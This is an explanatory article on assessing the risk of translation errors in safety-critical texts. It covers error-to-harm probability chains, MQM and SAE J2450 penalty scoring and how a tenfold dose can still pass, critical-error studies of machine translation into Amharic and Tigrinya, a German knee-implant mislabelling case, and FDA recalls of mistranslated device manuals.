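# Risk assessment of translation errors in medical, legal and industrial texts

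## What makes a translation safety-critical, and how its risk is reckoned

A safety-critical translation is one in which an error could injure or kill someone. Examples include discharge instructions, drug leaflets, device labels and machine manuals, because people act on them. More broadly, the term also covers texts in which an error could cause someone to lose their liberty or legal protection, such as a request for consent to a search or a statement in an asylum claim. Assessing the risk means asking how errors arise, how they reach a person, and how much harm they can do. These questions apply to both human translators and machine translation software. The software's error record is only meaningful when compared with what the reader would have without it, which may be a professional translation, a bystander's attempt, or no translation.

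*Translation risk management* (Ottmann and Canfora, 2020) gives the invented example of a German warning for people who wear an insulin pump. The pump delivers insulin under the skin through a thin tube, which is part of a replaceable "infusion set". The German original (the source text) tells users to check that the set is not connected to their body before they fill the tube. The English translation (the target text) omits "not", so it tells patients to make sure the set is connected.

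The example uses a real warning. The FDA's *Insulin Pumps*, the US regulator's advice for home users, tells patients never to fill an infusion set while wearing it, because they could receive more insulin than intended. The pump maker Tandem Diabetes gives its customers the same warning and says the result is hypoglycemia (low blood sugar). A glass of juice can treat a mild case, but a severe one can cause confusion and loss of consciousness.

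In *Übersetzungen richtig bewerten* ("Assessing translations properly"), Ottmann and Canfora (2017) describe a printed Italian leaflet that also lacked a "not". A Swiss manufacturer had packed it with its Dafalgan painkiller tablets. The word *non* was missing, so the leaflet said that children under nine could take the tablets. The manufacturer recalled three batches, and the health authority issued an urgent notice. Ottmann and Canfora list lost time, money and reputation among the consequences but do not mention any injured children.

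### From error to harm

Drug makers and regulators already have a vocabulary for this, and the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023) sets most of it out. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is damage to health. Severity measures the possible consequences of a hazard. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. In the pump example the error is the missing word, the hazard is a warning that now tells patients to do the dangerous thing, and the harm is hypoglycemia. (For texts that threaten liberty rather than health, "harm" has to stretch to cover detention or the loss of a legal right, which the guideline's definition does not.)

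"Error" also needs careful definition, because a translation can differ from its source and still be right. Ottmann and Canfora's 2017 article gives the example of a catalogue price that differs because the product is priced differently in the target market. A faithful translation can also be dangerous if the source contains a mistake.

The last term is detectability, which in translation is the chance that someone notices an error before acting on it. Some methods of risk assessment score it separately, beside probability and severity. But as the European Medicines Agency notes, detection matters because it lowers the probability of harm, so it can just as well go inside that probability. The whole path from error to harm then becomes a product:

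risk = P(harmful error) × P(nobody catches it) × P(someone acts on it) × P(harm follows) × severity

Each probability after the first assumes that the steps before it have happened. Suppose, for illustration, that one pump manual in 100 contains an error of this kind and that the checks before printing miss half of these errors. One in ten patients who read the surviving error follows it, because the rest learned the correct procedure in training, and one in five of those who follow it is harmed. Multiplying gives 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one chance in 10,000 that a given reader is harmed. Halving any one of the four probabilities halves the risk, so halving the translator's error rate reduces it as much as halving the share of errors that the checks miss.

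That average does not show that an error in a printed text can harm many people at once, because every copy carries the same mistake. If each manual goes to 5,000 patients, 199 manuals in 200 harm nobody through this error, and the remaining one harms about 100 people. A discharge sheet written for a single patient can have the same risk per reader, but an error in it harms at most that patient.

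The formula also covers only one kind of harm at a time. A real text can go wrong in many places, each with its own probabilities and severity, and the text's total risk is the sum of the risks at all of them.

Makers of medical devices use a shorter version of the chain. *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), a discussion on a forum for regulatory specialists, describes splitting the probability of harm in two, an approach the first contributor traces to an annex of ISO 14971, the international standard on device risk. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it leads to harm. For the pump, P1 covers everything up to the moment when a patient fills the tube while wearing it. One contributor compares the steps within P1 to the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens only when the holes in several layers of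 defense line up. The same contributor concedes that P1 is hard to estimate in practice, and that it should be a statistical distribution although people usually write down a single number.

The difficulty is worse for translations, because hardly anyone records how often readers act on errors. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* explains that the device standard allows experts to sort probabilities and severities into levels instead of requiring exact figures. This makes assessment more feasible but reduces agreement, because people imagine different harms and rate the same harm differently.

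Serious accidents are also too rare to count easily. Ottmann and Canfora therefore recommend studying near misses, which are errors that could have caused harm but did not, either because someone caught them or by luck. The missing "not", for example, is a near miss if a layout artist spots it while adjusting the page. The idea comes from the accident researcher Herbert Heinrich, who found that minor accidents and near misses in American industry far outnumbered fatal accidents and held that all of them had the same root causes. If that is also true of translation, the common events can help explain the rare ones. That is a big assumption, though Ottmann and Canfora report that one accident database they compiled shows a pattern comparable to that of accidents at work.

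Documented cases rarely supply every factor needed to calculate risk. A recall is evidence that an error got past the manufacturer's checks, but it is little help in estimating how many readers followed the faulty text. When doctors grade the errors in machine-translated discharge instructions, they measure how often harmful errors arise and estimate the consequences, but no patient has acted on the translations. A court record may establish in detail what one person did after reading a bad translation, but not how often that happens. Each of these sources informs one or two factors, and the others have to come from elsewhere.

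### Quality, and whose risk it is

Assessing a translation's risk is different from judging its quality. According to Ottmann and Canfora, a client and a translation company negotiate quality and record it in a brief, including how polished the style should be and which terms to use. A client may reasonably pay for lower quality. The two parties cannot negotiate risk in this way, because their agreement does not change the chance that a patient fills the tube while wearing it. They can discuss how serious the risk is and what to do about it, but they have to assess it first.

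A translation can pass a quality check and still be dangerous. Translation companies commonly grade a text by counting errors, giving more points to the worse kinds, and failing it above some limit. In their 2017 article, Ottmann and Canfora print a sample form, with arbitrary values, for a text of 1,000 words. One language error, one error of meaning and one error of style add up to 16 points against a limit of 40, so the text passes, even though the error of meaning could be a missing "not".

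We also have to ask who bears the risk. If a mistranslated chainsaw manual leads a reader to injure a leg, the reader suffers the injury, while the manufacturer and the translator may have to pay damages. In *Risikomanagement für Übersetzungen*, Canfora and Ottmann (2015) name complying with regulations and limiting product-liability and safety risks as the main goals in translating technical documentation. A client who pursues those goals will usually protect the reader as well.

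The harm a translation error does to readers doesn't always match the risk to the organization responsible. When a Spanish fashion company advertised a type of bracelet known in Spanish as a *pulsera esclava*, the French version called it a "slave bracelet", a name the French do not use. The company faced outrage and calls for a boycott, though no reader was in danger. The opposite case is more worrying. If a clinic hands out a wrong instruction, a patient takes too much of a drug at home, and nobody connects the two, the harm is severe but the clinic's risk is close to nil. An organization that manages only its own exposure has little reason to look for errors like that.

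Translation research has mostly approached risk from the supplier's side. The handbook entry *Risk in translation* identifies two approaches since the mid-2000s, one on how risk shapes translators' decisions and the other on the economics of risk management in the translation industry. For legal texts, Griebel (2024), in *Risiken der außerinstitutionellen (maschinellen) Rechtsübersetzung*, extends Canfora and Ottmann's method to human and machine translation outside public institutions and examines which stakeholders bear each risk. In such settings, the reader may have the most to lose and the least influence over the translation. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) names legal communication, asylum procedures and access to health care as areas where machine translation is spreading and errors may keep people from making informed decisions.

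### How machine translation works, and how it fails

A human translator can miss a "not" in the course of ordinary work. Many translators use software that stores past translations and offers them again when a similar sentence turns up. Ottmann and Canfora mention translators who leave a 99% match unchecked because the client does not pay for checking matches that close, even though the 1% difference may be a negation.

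Software loses it differently. A neural machine translation system is a network that has learned from millions of sentences paired with human translations. It first cuts the source text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. One part of the network, the encoder, adjusts those numbers to fit the surrounding words, so that "set" in "infusion set" ends up different from "set" in "set the alarm". Another part, the decoder, writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows, given the source and what it has written so far. The system picks a likely token, adds it, and repeats. For a source text x and a translation made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole is

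P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

Training adjusts the network so that the human translations in its data become more probable.

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, also write token by token. Most have no separate encoder. They learn mainly by predicting the next token in huge amounts of ordinary text, and are then trained to follow instructions. The text to translate is part of what the user types in. An LLM can use a whole document, a glossary or a description of the reader, whereas older neural systems usually translate each sentence separately.

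Both designs output a likely sequence of words, which can still be wrong. Nothing in the basic procedure forces the decoder to account for every word of the source, so it can drop a clause and still produce a well-formed sentence (omission). Dropping a negation is a small but dangerous omission. An instruction that loses its "not" can become "Make sure the set is connected before you fill the tubing", which is natural English, perhaps more natural than the correct version. Standard training treats a missed "not" as one wrong token among many, regardless of the harm to the patient. Numbers are vulnerable because 15 mg and 50 mg fit equally well into the same sentence. The system may also choose the wrong sense of a word, such as "discharge", which can mean a patient's release from hospital or the fluid from a wound. When the source is garbled, or in a language the system handles poorly, the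 decoder may produce plausible text that has no basis in the source.

Better models make such errors less often, but how much less often depends on the language and the text. Systems generally do worse in low-resource languages, such as Somali and Tigrinya, which have little digital text to train on. Rare vocabulary also matters. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested LLM translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture, and estimated that the fifth of passages with the most unusual wording contained 49% of the major errors. Scripture is very different from modern medical text, but the paper cites a similar result for Galen's Greek medical writings, where rare terminology strongly predicted catastrophic failures, and modern medicine also has many rare terms. Unusual wording can help identify passages that deserve a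 closer look, but it can't show whether a particular translation is wrong.

Errors are harder to notice when a translation reads smoothly. Specialists distinguish adequacy, how much of the source's information survives, from fluency, how well the translation reads. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on how people use machine translation, reports that fluency errors tend to lower readers' trust more than adequacy errors, although adequacy errors can mislead them more. A clumsy sentence puts readers on guard, but the pump warning still reads smoothly without its "not", so readers are less likely to catch the error and probably more likely to obey it.

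Most people who use machine translation are poorly placed to check it. Carpuat and colleagues cite an estimate that 99.97% of users are not professional translators, and point out that LLMs can build translation into a larger task, so readers may not know it took place. The usual professional safeguard is post-editing, in which a qualified person corrects the machine's output before anyone uses it, but clinics and police stations often have nobody who reads both languages. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) proposes using LLMs to flag dangerous errors before publication, with people still reviewing the results because false alarms and excessive trust in the software remain risks.

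All of this concerns written translation. Interpreters render speech or sign language while people are talking, and a puzzled listener can ask for clarification, a safeguard that a leaflet lacks. Phone apps fall in between. They turn typed or spoken words into text during a conversation, so either side can query an odd sentence but has no reason to query a fluent one that is wrong.

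## How scoring systems grade translation errors

Researchers judge machine translation systems with penalty points much like those on the form under which a text with a missing "not" could pass, so readers of their results need to know what a point represents.

### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

The usual framework is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). It came out of an EU-funded project in 2014, and the MQM Council, a voluntary group of specialists, now maintains it. The annual Conference on Machine Translation has used it since 2021 to judge competing systems. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) sets out the current version.

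MQM groups translation errors into seven broad categories, including accuracy and style, each divided into narrower types. Accuracy, for example, covers additions, omissions and mistranslations, and mistranslation includes "false friends", words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning. Few users need every type, so a project manager picks the ones that matter for the text. A linguist then compares the source with the target, marks each error and gives it one of four severity levels.

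| Severity | What it means | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how usable, clear or reliable the text is | 1 |
| Major | Serious effect on use or understanding, for example through a significant change of meaning | 5 |
| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or carries a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm | 25 |

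The multipliers are defaults. Users can change them, although Lommel and colleagues want each step to be several times larger than the last. An MQM tutorial, *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), has the same four numbers and works through an example. Its sample contains ten minor errors and two major ones, and the major ones belong to a type that the project manager has decided to count double. That makes 10 × 1 + 2 × 5 × 2 = 30 points. In general:

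penalty points = sum over all errors of (severity multiplier × weight of the error type)

score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ number of words)

If the tutorial's sample had 1,000 words, it would score 97.0. The client decides beforehand what score is good enough. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a buyer of legal translation might tolerate 5 penalty points per 1,000 words, a score of 99.5. For technical help that users write for one another, 28 points (97.2) might be acceptable.

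Scores clustered just below 100 are hard to read, so the Council also offers a "calibrated" version that stretches the scale. Suppose a client tolerates 20 penalty points per 1,000 words and wants that limit to appear as a score of 85. Each penalty point then lowers the score by 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75, and a text with 15.6 penalty points per 1,000 words scores 100 − 11.7 = 88.3. Stretching the scale makes scores easier to compare across projects but does not change which translations pass.

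### SAE J2450 and ISO 5060

Car makers had started on the problem earlier. According to SAE International (2005), the engineers' association, manufacturers had their own reviewers in each country mark up translated service information, but there was no common measure like those factories apply to parts. The association set up a task force in 1997 to produce one, called J2450.

Schütz (1999), in *Deploying the SAE J2450 Translation Quality Metric in MT Projects*, described the first proposal for the J2450 metric. It had eight classes of error: wrong term, omission, grammatical error, wrong word order, misspelling, punctuation error, superfluous text and a miscellaneous class. The reviewer called each error serious or minor and gave it a weight from 1 to 5, according to its consequences for the repair. In one of the task force's examples, English "replace" may become *replacer* in French, which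 means to put a part back, or *remplacer*, which means to fit a new one. A mechanic who reads *replacer* where *remplacer* was meant may refit the worn part.

The later standard, SAE International's *J2450_201608 Translation Quality Metric* (2016), covers service information in any target language, whether a person or a machine translated it. SAE considers it unsuitable for owner's manuals and marketing because it does not measure style. According to *Introduction to SAE J2450*, a guide by the translation company Milestone Localization, a reviewer who cannot tell whether an error is serious or minor must call it serious. MQM's defaults have no such rule. It is a sensible precaution when the text is about brakes, though some minor errors will be graded as serious.

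ISO 5060, published in February 2024, is broader. ISO's *Translation services* (2024) gives guidance on evaluating human translations, post-edited machine translations and raw machine output, as well as on sampling and evaluators' qualifications. Like MQM, it uses error types and penalty points to produce a score and a rating. It covers only evaluation by people. Balbo reports in *ISO 5060:2024*, a piece for a British trade association, that the standard favours adaptable measures over rigid requirements. Two companies can therefore follow ISO 5060 and still penalise the same error differently.

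Scoring systems may divide penalty points by different measures of text length. ISO 5060 allows evaluators to count characters instead of words, and the European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* does so. Twenty-five penalty points in a text of 1,000 words give an MQM score of 97.5. If that text has 6,000 characters, the Parliament's formula gives a score of 99.6 for the same 25 points.

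### A tenfold dose in a tidy leaflet

A hypothetical 1,000-word leaflet for a children's liquid medicine has two translations. Translation A has 30 minor errors, such as misplaced commas and clumsy word order, but all its instructions are right. Translation B's only error is a dose of 5 ml instead of 0.5 ml. All error types have a weight of 1.

With MQM's default multipliers, A collects 30 penalty points and scores 97.0, while B, which contains the tenfold overdose, collects 25 and scores 97.5. B therefore ranks higher, and at a limit of 28 points per 1,000 words it passes while A, the clumsy translation, fails. A client with a limit of 10 would reject both, which would keep the overdose from reaching patients, but judging by the scores, B would still appear to need slightly less repair than A.

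The ranking depends on what a critical error costs:

| Points for one critical error | Score of A (30 minor errors) | Score of B (tenfold dose) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.0 | 99.5 | B |
| 10 | 97.0 | 99.0 | B |
| 25 (MQM default) | 97.0 | 97.5 | B |
| 50 | 97.0 | 95.0 | A |
| 100 | 97.0 | 90.0 | A |

B scores worse than A only if the penalty for a critical error exceeds 30 points, because A contains 30 minor errors. A higher multiplier raises this threshold but does not remove it. With a penalty of 100 points, 101 comma errors still outweigh a translation error that causes an overdose. In the first J2450 proposal, the worst error has a weight of 5, so six of the slightest errors outweigh it.

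If a reviewer uses the default scale but labels the wrong dose "major" instead of "critical", B scores 99.5, as in the first row. That score meets even the limit suggested for legal translation.

The score also depends on the length of the text, because it is an average over all the words. If the wrong dose is in a document of 5,000 words with no other errors, the 25 points shrink to 5 per 1,000 words and the score rises to 99.5, although a parent who measures out 5 ml still gives the child the same overdose. *About document level score calculation*, a help page by the translation company DeepL on its own quality scores, explains that a single error has less impact on a longer text.

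Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations who would fail a one-page sample for one major mistranslation, but would set the limit for seven pages at three or four rather than seven. In their newest scoring model, the number of tolerated errors therefore grows more slowly than the text, which reflects how readers lose patience as errors accumulate. A single dangerous sentence still counts for less in a long document than in a short one.

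A pass/fail rule avoids the averaging. If one critical error fails a text, B fails at any length and with any multiplier. Many scoring systems already have such a rule, according to Lommel and colleagues. The rule doesn't distinguish a translation with one critical error from one with twenty, so it makes sense to report the number of critical errors beside the verdict.

The rule works only if somebody reads the sentence and recognises it as critical. Evaluators often read only a sample because qualified linguists are scarce and expensive, as the tutorial page *Preliminary Stage* explains. An evaluator who reads a randomly chosen fifth of a long document has about a one-in-five chance of seeing the dose sentence. For a safety-critical text, it would be better to read every sentence that contains a dose or a warning, however much of the rest is read.

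Recognizing errors is a harder problem. Lommel and colleagues cite research in which trained linguists disagreed about where an error begins and ends, what type it is and how severe it is. They attribute this to language itself, and they trust scores only for larger samples, where differences between evaluators tend to even out. An earlier study by some of the same researchers estimated that a stable score needs more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words. Using samples this large is reasonable for comparing suppliers, but the pass/fail rule depends on judgments of single sentences, where evaluators agree least.

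### More errors, or worse ones

Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, scored real translations with and without a rule of this kind. Three large language models from 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each translated 20 passages by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Ten passages came from *On Mixtures*, a theoretical work that already exists in English, and ten from a collection of drug recipes that nobody had translated before. At least two specialists marked errors in each of the 60 translations without knowing which model had produced it, then settled their differences by discussion.

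The 30 translations from *On Mixtures* contained 170 errors, of which 5 were critical. The 30 from the drug recipes contained 265 errors, of which 57 were critical. The drug recipes had 1.6 times as many errors but more than eleven times as many critical ones. The number of minor errors was almost the same, 103 against 105.

The specialists used MQM's default multipliers and passed any translation that scored at least 87. In a 250-word passage, one critical error deducts 10 points, so a translation with no other errors still passes with 90. By score alone, 19 of the 30 drug-recipe translations passed. When Zainaldin and colleagues also failed every translation with a critical error, 13 passed. For *On Mixtures*, the number fell from 29 to 26. They think the score alone may suit experts who can find and correct an isolated error, but they recommend the stricter rule for readers who can't check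 the Greek, who are in the same position as most patients with a translated leaflet.

The drug recipes' mean score of 79.9 was also misleading, because quality varied widely between passages. Two of the ten passages, both full of rare ingredient names, contained 40 of the 57 critical errors, while the other eight averaged 91.4. COMET, a widely used automatic measure of translation quality, barely reflected this drop in quality. It gave 73.3 out of 100 to a translation that the specialists had scored at zero.

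"Critical" here refers to damage to meaning, and these translations are unlikely to be used to treat wounds. However, 35 of the 57 critical errors concerned the names of minerals and plants, and similar mistakes in a modern pharmacy's instructions could lead someone to use the wrong ingredient.

### Lists of critical errors

Instead of grading every error and then looking for the worst, an evaluator can look only for errors with grave consequences. Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, developed a list for this purpose. They took five categories from a 2021 competition in which researchers built software to detect critical errors:

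- toxicity, where a translation adds, removes or distorts hate, abuse or profanity
- health and safety risks
- names of people, organisations and places
- sentiment or negation, such as a lost "not"
- numbers, times, dates and units

They also added a category for instructions that would no longer lead to the intended result, and a last one for any other critical change of meaning. The list mixes consequences (a health risk) with kinds of content (a number), so some errors fit two categories. The tenfold dose, for example, is both a health risk and a wrong number.

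Al Sharou and Specia tested the list on 100 English sentences from discussions among Wikipedia editors. They translated the sentences with Google Translate, Bing and Systran between November 2021 and March 2022. For each target language (Chinese, Italian and Arabic), three translators decided whether each sentence contained a critical error and, if so, named the type of the first one they found. Al Sharou and Specia measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when translators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance.

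| Target language | Sentences with a critical error, out of 100 (average) | Kappa: is there a critical error? | Kappa: which type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 28 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Italian | 31 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Arabic | 50 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

These are good results for the yes-or-no question. In the 2021 competition, three professional translators judged each of 10,000 translations, and their agreement was low. The comparison somewhat favors the new study, because Al Sharou and Specia chose half of their sentences for features that machines often mistranslate, such as insults and misspellings, and the resulting errors may have been easy to spot. They also suspected that two of the Chinese annotators had worked together. Because of how the sentences were chosen, the figures of 28 to 50 sentences in 100 don't measure how often errors occur in ordinary texts.

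The test also provides little evidence about the categories that matter most for medicine. Most of the errors involved toxicity, and the annotators' 900 judgments included only three labels for health and safety and two for numbers. One of the three health and safety labels concerned teenagers with "gerd", a disorder in which stomach acid rises into the gullet. The Chinese translation called it "root disease". Other examples suggest legal dangers. In a sentence about the word "Irish", all three systems translated a capitalised "IS" into the Arabic for Islamic State.

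The annotators' explanations of their disagreements are perhaps more useful than the scores. Some found it hard to ignore lesser errors and marked bad grammar as critical. Others skipped the training and misunderstood the categories. Some read only the translation, so they missed errors in sentences that sounded fluent.

### A medical list for Amharic and Tigrinya

Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, built a list from medical texts. They used Google Translate to translate English sentences into Amharic and Tigrinya, two languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea. For each language, 250 sentences came from the World Health Organization's general health information and 250 from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and rated its clinical risk from insignificant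 to life-threatening. A physician who speaks both languages checked the labels.

They found six sources of error:

- **Medical terms and procedures.** Google Translate consistently rendered "antibiotic" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya.
- **Omissions.** An instruction not to put weight on a limb lost its negation and became "strict weight bearing".
- **Words with several senses.** "Stool" became a small chair in Amharic.
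- **Word order and tense.** A patient who had already received a transfusion read that one was still to come.
- **Figurative language.** Advice to "wean down" a medication turned into advice to cut off breasts.
- **Units.** A warning threshold of 5 pounds became 5 kilograms, more than twice as much.

Mistranslated terms and procedures caused most of the high-risk and life-threatening errors. Omissions were especially harmful when they removed a negation or the name of a drug. Of the hospital text translations, 46.6% were inadequate, compared with 38.5% for the general information. In Amharic, 7.75% of the inadequate translations of hospital sentences were life-threatening, while the general information had one life-threatening translation. A system that translates public health leaflets adequately may therefore still be unsafe for translating a patient's own instructions.

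The percentages are probably higher than they would be for an average document, because Nigatu and colleagues chose sentences that would produce a wide range of errors. They selected sentences by the number of medical terms and deliberately included many whose meaning changed when translated into the target language and back.

They then tried to make the translations safer without altering Google Translate. In the first test, the language model Llama 4 Maverick simplified each English sentence before translation. This removed some ambiguities and converted 5 pounds to 2.27 kilograms, which Google Translate preserved. But the model also invented details, such as changing "stump" to the remaining part of the patient's hand when the original had not specified a limb.

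The second test used pivoting, which means translating into an intermediate language first. Nigatu and colleagues chose Arabic, which is related to both target languages and has far more digital text. In a pilot with 50 sentences, only 6% of the Arabic translations were inadequate. Pivoting helped with ambiguous words. For example, the direct translation described a disease that "has been progressing" as improving, and translating through Arabic corrected the error.

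In the hospital texts, paraphrasing reduced the share of high-risk translations by 3.6 percentage points for Amharic, and pivoting reduced it by 6.8 points for Tigrinya. Both methods made life-threatening errors rarer but did not eliminate them. Neither could supply a word that the system lacked, so it still translated "antibiotic" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya. Nigatu and colleagues note that partial success also creates a danger, because once the ambiguity is gone, the remaining errors are clear, confidently worded instructions to do the wrong thing.

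A general-purpose language model did not solve the problem at the time. In a few trials, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced Amharic words that do not exist and translated ticks, the parasites, as editions of a publication.

### Severity is not harm

The main objection to scoring systems is that an error's linguistic severity differs from the harm it can cause. The W3C glossary *MQM Terminology* defines severity by how much an error affects the text's usability. A misplaced decimal point may be lethal in a dose but harmless in the width of the medicine's box. MQM's critical grade combines severity and harm, covering errors that either make the text unfit for its purpose or create a risk of serious harm.

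A penalty may reflect the needs of someone other than the reader. Schütz's adaptation of J2450 for machine translation gave every spelling error by the software the maximum penalty because it pointed to a fault that the developers needed to fix, although most of those misspellings would not hinder a mechanic reading the text.

Defenders of scoring reply that the weights should vary from project to project. *Preliminary Stage* states as a principle of MQM that there is no universal metric, and that an error that is critical in one project can be minor or neutral in another. A client can give accuracy more weight than style in a legal text, or lower the number of points tolerated. Some of the newest software still leaves this choice to people. In one mode of the translation platform translate5, AI marks the errors, but the project manager sets the weights used to compute the score.

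A weight applies to every error of its type, so doubling the weight of wrong numbers raises the penalty for a wrong box width as well as for a wrong dose. To distinguish the two, an evaluator has to judge each error in context. Transius, a research centre at the University of Geneva, includes this in its framework for the texts of international institutions, in which the penalty for a type of error varies with context and even a punctuation error can be critical. The evaluator then has to know which contexts are dangerous. A linguist may see that a dose of 0.5 has become 5 without knowing whether that amount of the drug would hurt anyone.

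The other reply is to have subject experts grade the consequences, as Nigatu and colleagues did with their physician and as clinicians have done with discharge instructions in other studies. Such a scale comes much closer to measuring harm, but it usually leaves out whether the reader would notice the error. A patient who reads that the hospital is sending them home with oral insecticide has good reason to ask a question, even though the annotators rated that sentence life-threatening. "Strict weight bearing" sounds like an ordinary instruction, and a patient with a broken leg may follow it.

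## Mistranslated medical devices: knee implants, recalls and a drug trial

A physician who rates a mistranslated sentence as life-threatening is predicting the harm it could cause. Accident reports and product recalls document errors that have already reached the people who use the text. These records are few and uneven, because somebody has to notice the problem, trace it to the wording and make it public. But they can show which safeguards failed, and sometimes what happened to the patients.

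### Forty-seven knee operations

An artificial knee includes a metal cap for the end of the thigh bone. Surgeons fix some versions in place with bone cement, while others have a porous surface that the bone grows into. In May 2006 a German hospital started using an American implant that came in both versions. By March 2007 its surgeons had implanted the version meant for cement without cement in 47 consecutive patients. *Errors in handling and manufacturing of orthopaedic implants* (Fakler, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) reconstructs the case from German newspaper reports.

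The English label on the box read "non-modular cemented". "Non-modular" means the part comes in one piece. Hospital staff applied the "non" to "cemented" and took the label to mean "without cement". The boxes ended up on the shelf for cementless parts, and surgeons implanted the parts without cement.

By September 2007, 30 of the 47 patients had had a second operation and four more were due to have one. The other 13 had reported no complaints. The last probability in the chain from error to harm, that harm follows once someone acts on the error, was therefore at least 34 in 47, or 72%. It may have risen later, because the most recent patients had received their implants only about six months earlier.

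The account by Fakler and colleagues contains five points at which someone could have prevented or caught the error:

1. The manufacturer could have put a German label on the box. German law required product information in German, but not specifically on the packaging.
2. The package contained German instructions, which the staff could have compared with their own reading of the label.
3. According to the hospital's spokesperson, a company representative was supervising when the boxes went onto the wrong shelf. The same representative attended knee operations to advise the surgeons.
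4. The cemented part is smooth and the cementless part is porous. Neither the surgeons nor the staff who handed them the implants noticed.
5. The mismatch between implant and operation recurred 47 times, and no routine check picked it up.

The discovery came from a new packaging sticker, not from any of the five. About a year later, the staff saw the German for "without cement" on a sticker on the real cementless version and realized that the boxes they had been using must be the other kind.

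In Ottmann and Canfora's version, the "without cement" sticker was on the boxes of the cemented implant, so they were put on the wrong shelf. Their source is the article by Fakler and colleagues, in which the sticker is on the right boxes and exposes the mistake. If Fakler and colleagues are right, the error came from a missing translation rather than a bad one. The box had no German label, so people who weren't translators relied on their own reading of the English. That is one of the alternatives machine translation has to be judged against, and here it led to dozens of repeat operations.

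Suppose that three people at each of the 47 operations could have noticed the error, each with an independent one-in-twenty chance. The probability that all of them would miss it every time is 0.95¹⁴¹, or about one in 1,400. Either their chances of noticing it were even smaller, or they were not independent. The second explanation is plausible because once a box stood on the cementless shelf, anyone who took it had reason to believe that it was cementless, and an adviser from the manufacturer who raised no objection would have strengthened that belief. In the Swiss cheese model, the first mistake opened holes in the later layers. A risk assessment that multiplied the failure rates of the separate checks would have made the hospital look much safer than it was.

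The evidence for some details is thin. The claim about the representative comes from the hospital, which had an interest in sharing the blame, and the manufacturer did not comment on it. The manufacturer said it had sold the implant in Germany for 15 years without reports of serious problems. If the boxes had the same English label all that time, other hospitals must have read it correctly or caught the mistake early.

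Fakler and colleagues recommend clear labels on every container and wrapping in the language of the country where surgeons use the implant. They also recommend registries that could reveal when the type of implant doesn't match the operation. With a German label, staff would not have needed to translate, and a registry would have limited the damage after the first few patients.

### Recalls and the FDA's scale of danger

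Ottmann and Canfora's 2020 example of a missing "not" was invented, but the same kind of error has since appeared in a real manual. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall t:slim X2 insulin pump with interoperable technology* (2026), the Czech user guide for one of Tandem's insulin pumps contained several translation errors. The most significant was an instruction to verify that the infusion set was connected to the body, when users should verify that it is not. In January 2026 Tandem asked customers to discard the guide and use a corrected version online. The recall covered 1,380 units in the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

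Unlike an MQM score, the FDA's scale does not depend on how long the text is or how many other errors it contains. As Johner Institute's *Performing FDA recalls correctly* explains, the agency assigns each recall a class that reflects how great a health hazard the product presents:

- **Class I:** a reasonable probability of serious health problems or death
- **Class II:** a possible temporary or reversible health problem, or a slight chance of a serious one
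- **Class III:** unlikely to cause any health problem or injury

These descriptions follow a plain-language summary on the Maine Legislature's website. The classes reflect both the severity and the likelihood of harm, so Class II covers a mild harm that is quite likely as well as a deadly one that is improbable. The Czech recall is in Class II, although severe hypoglycemia can make a person lose consciousness. The FDA may have judged that serious harm was unlikely, perhaps because most users learn the procedure in training, but it does not publish its reasoning in the recall entry.

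Three recalls from 2022 are also in Class II:

| Product | Language | Error | Number recalled | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartWare heart pump | Finnish and Turkish | Unspecified errors in displays and manuals | 59 controllers | None listed |
| CooperSurgical embryo-thawing kit | Spanish | 5 minutes instead of 5 seconds | 403 kits | None listed |
| Baxter Prismaflex blood filter | Estonian | Contradictory limits on body weight | 29,764 of one model | No reports of serious injury |
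| Tandem insulin pump (2026) | Czech | "Connected" instead of "not connected" | 1,380 units | None listed |

"None listed" is weak evidence of safety, because the FDA's public recall entries have no field for injuries and the agency keeps reports of harm in a separate database. Only Baxter's letter to its customers directly addresses whether anyone was harmed.

The heart pump is the best case for comparing translation errors with other faults. Surgeons implant it in people with severe heart failure, and a controller outside the body runs it. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall HeartWare Ventricular Assist Device (HVAD) System* (2022) lists errors in the Finnish and Turkish translations of the controller and monitor displays, the instructions for use, the patient manual and the guide for emergency responders. Medtronic, the pump's manufacturer, told hospital coordinators about the errors by mail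 and in person and gave them a template for informing patients. The faulty sentences are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous they were.

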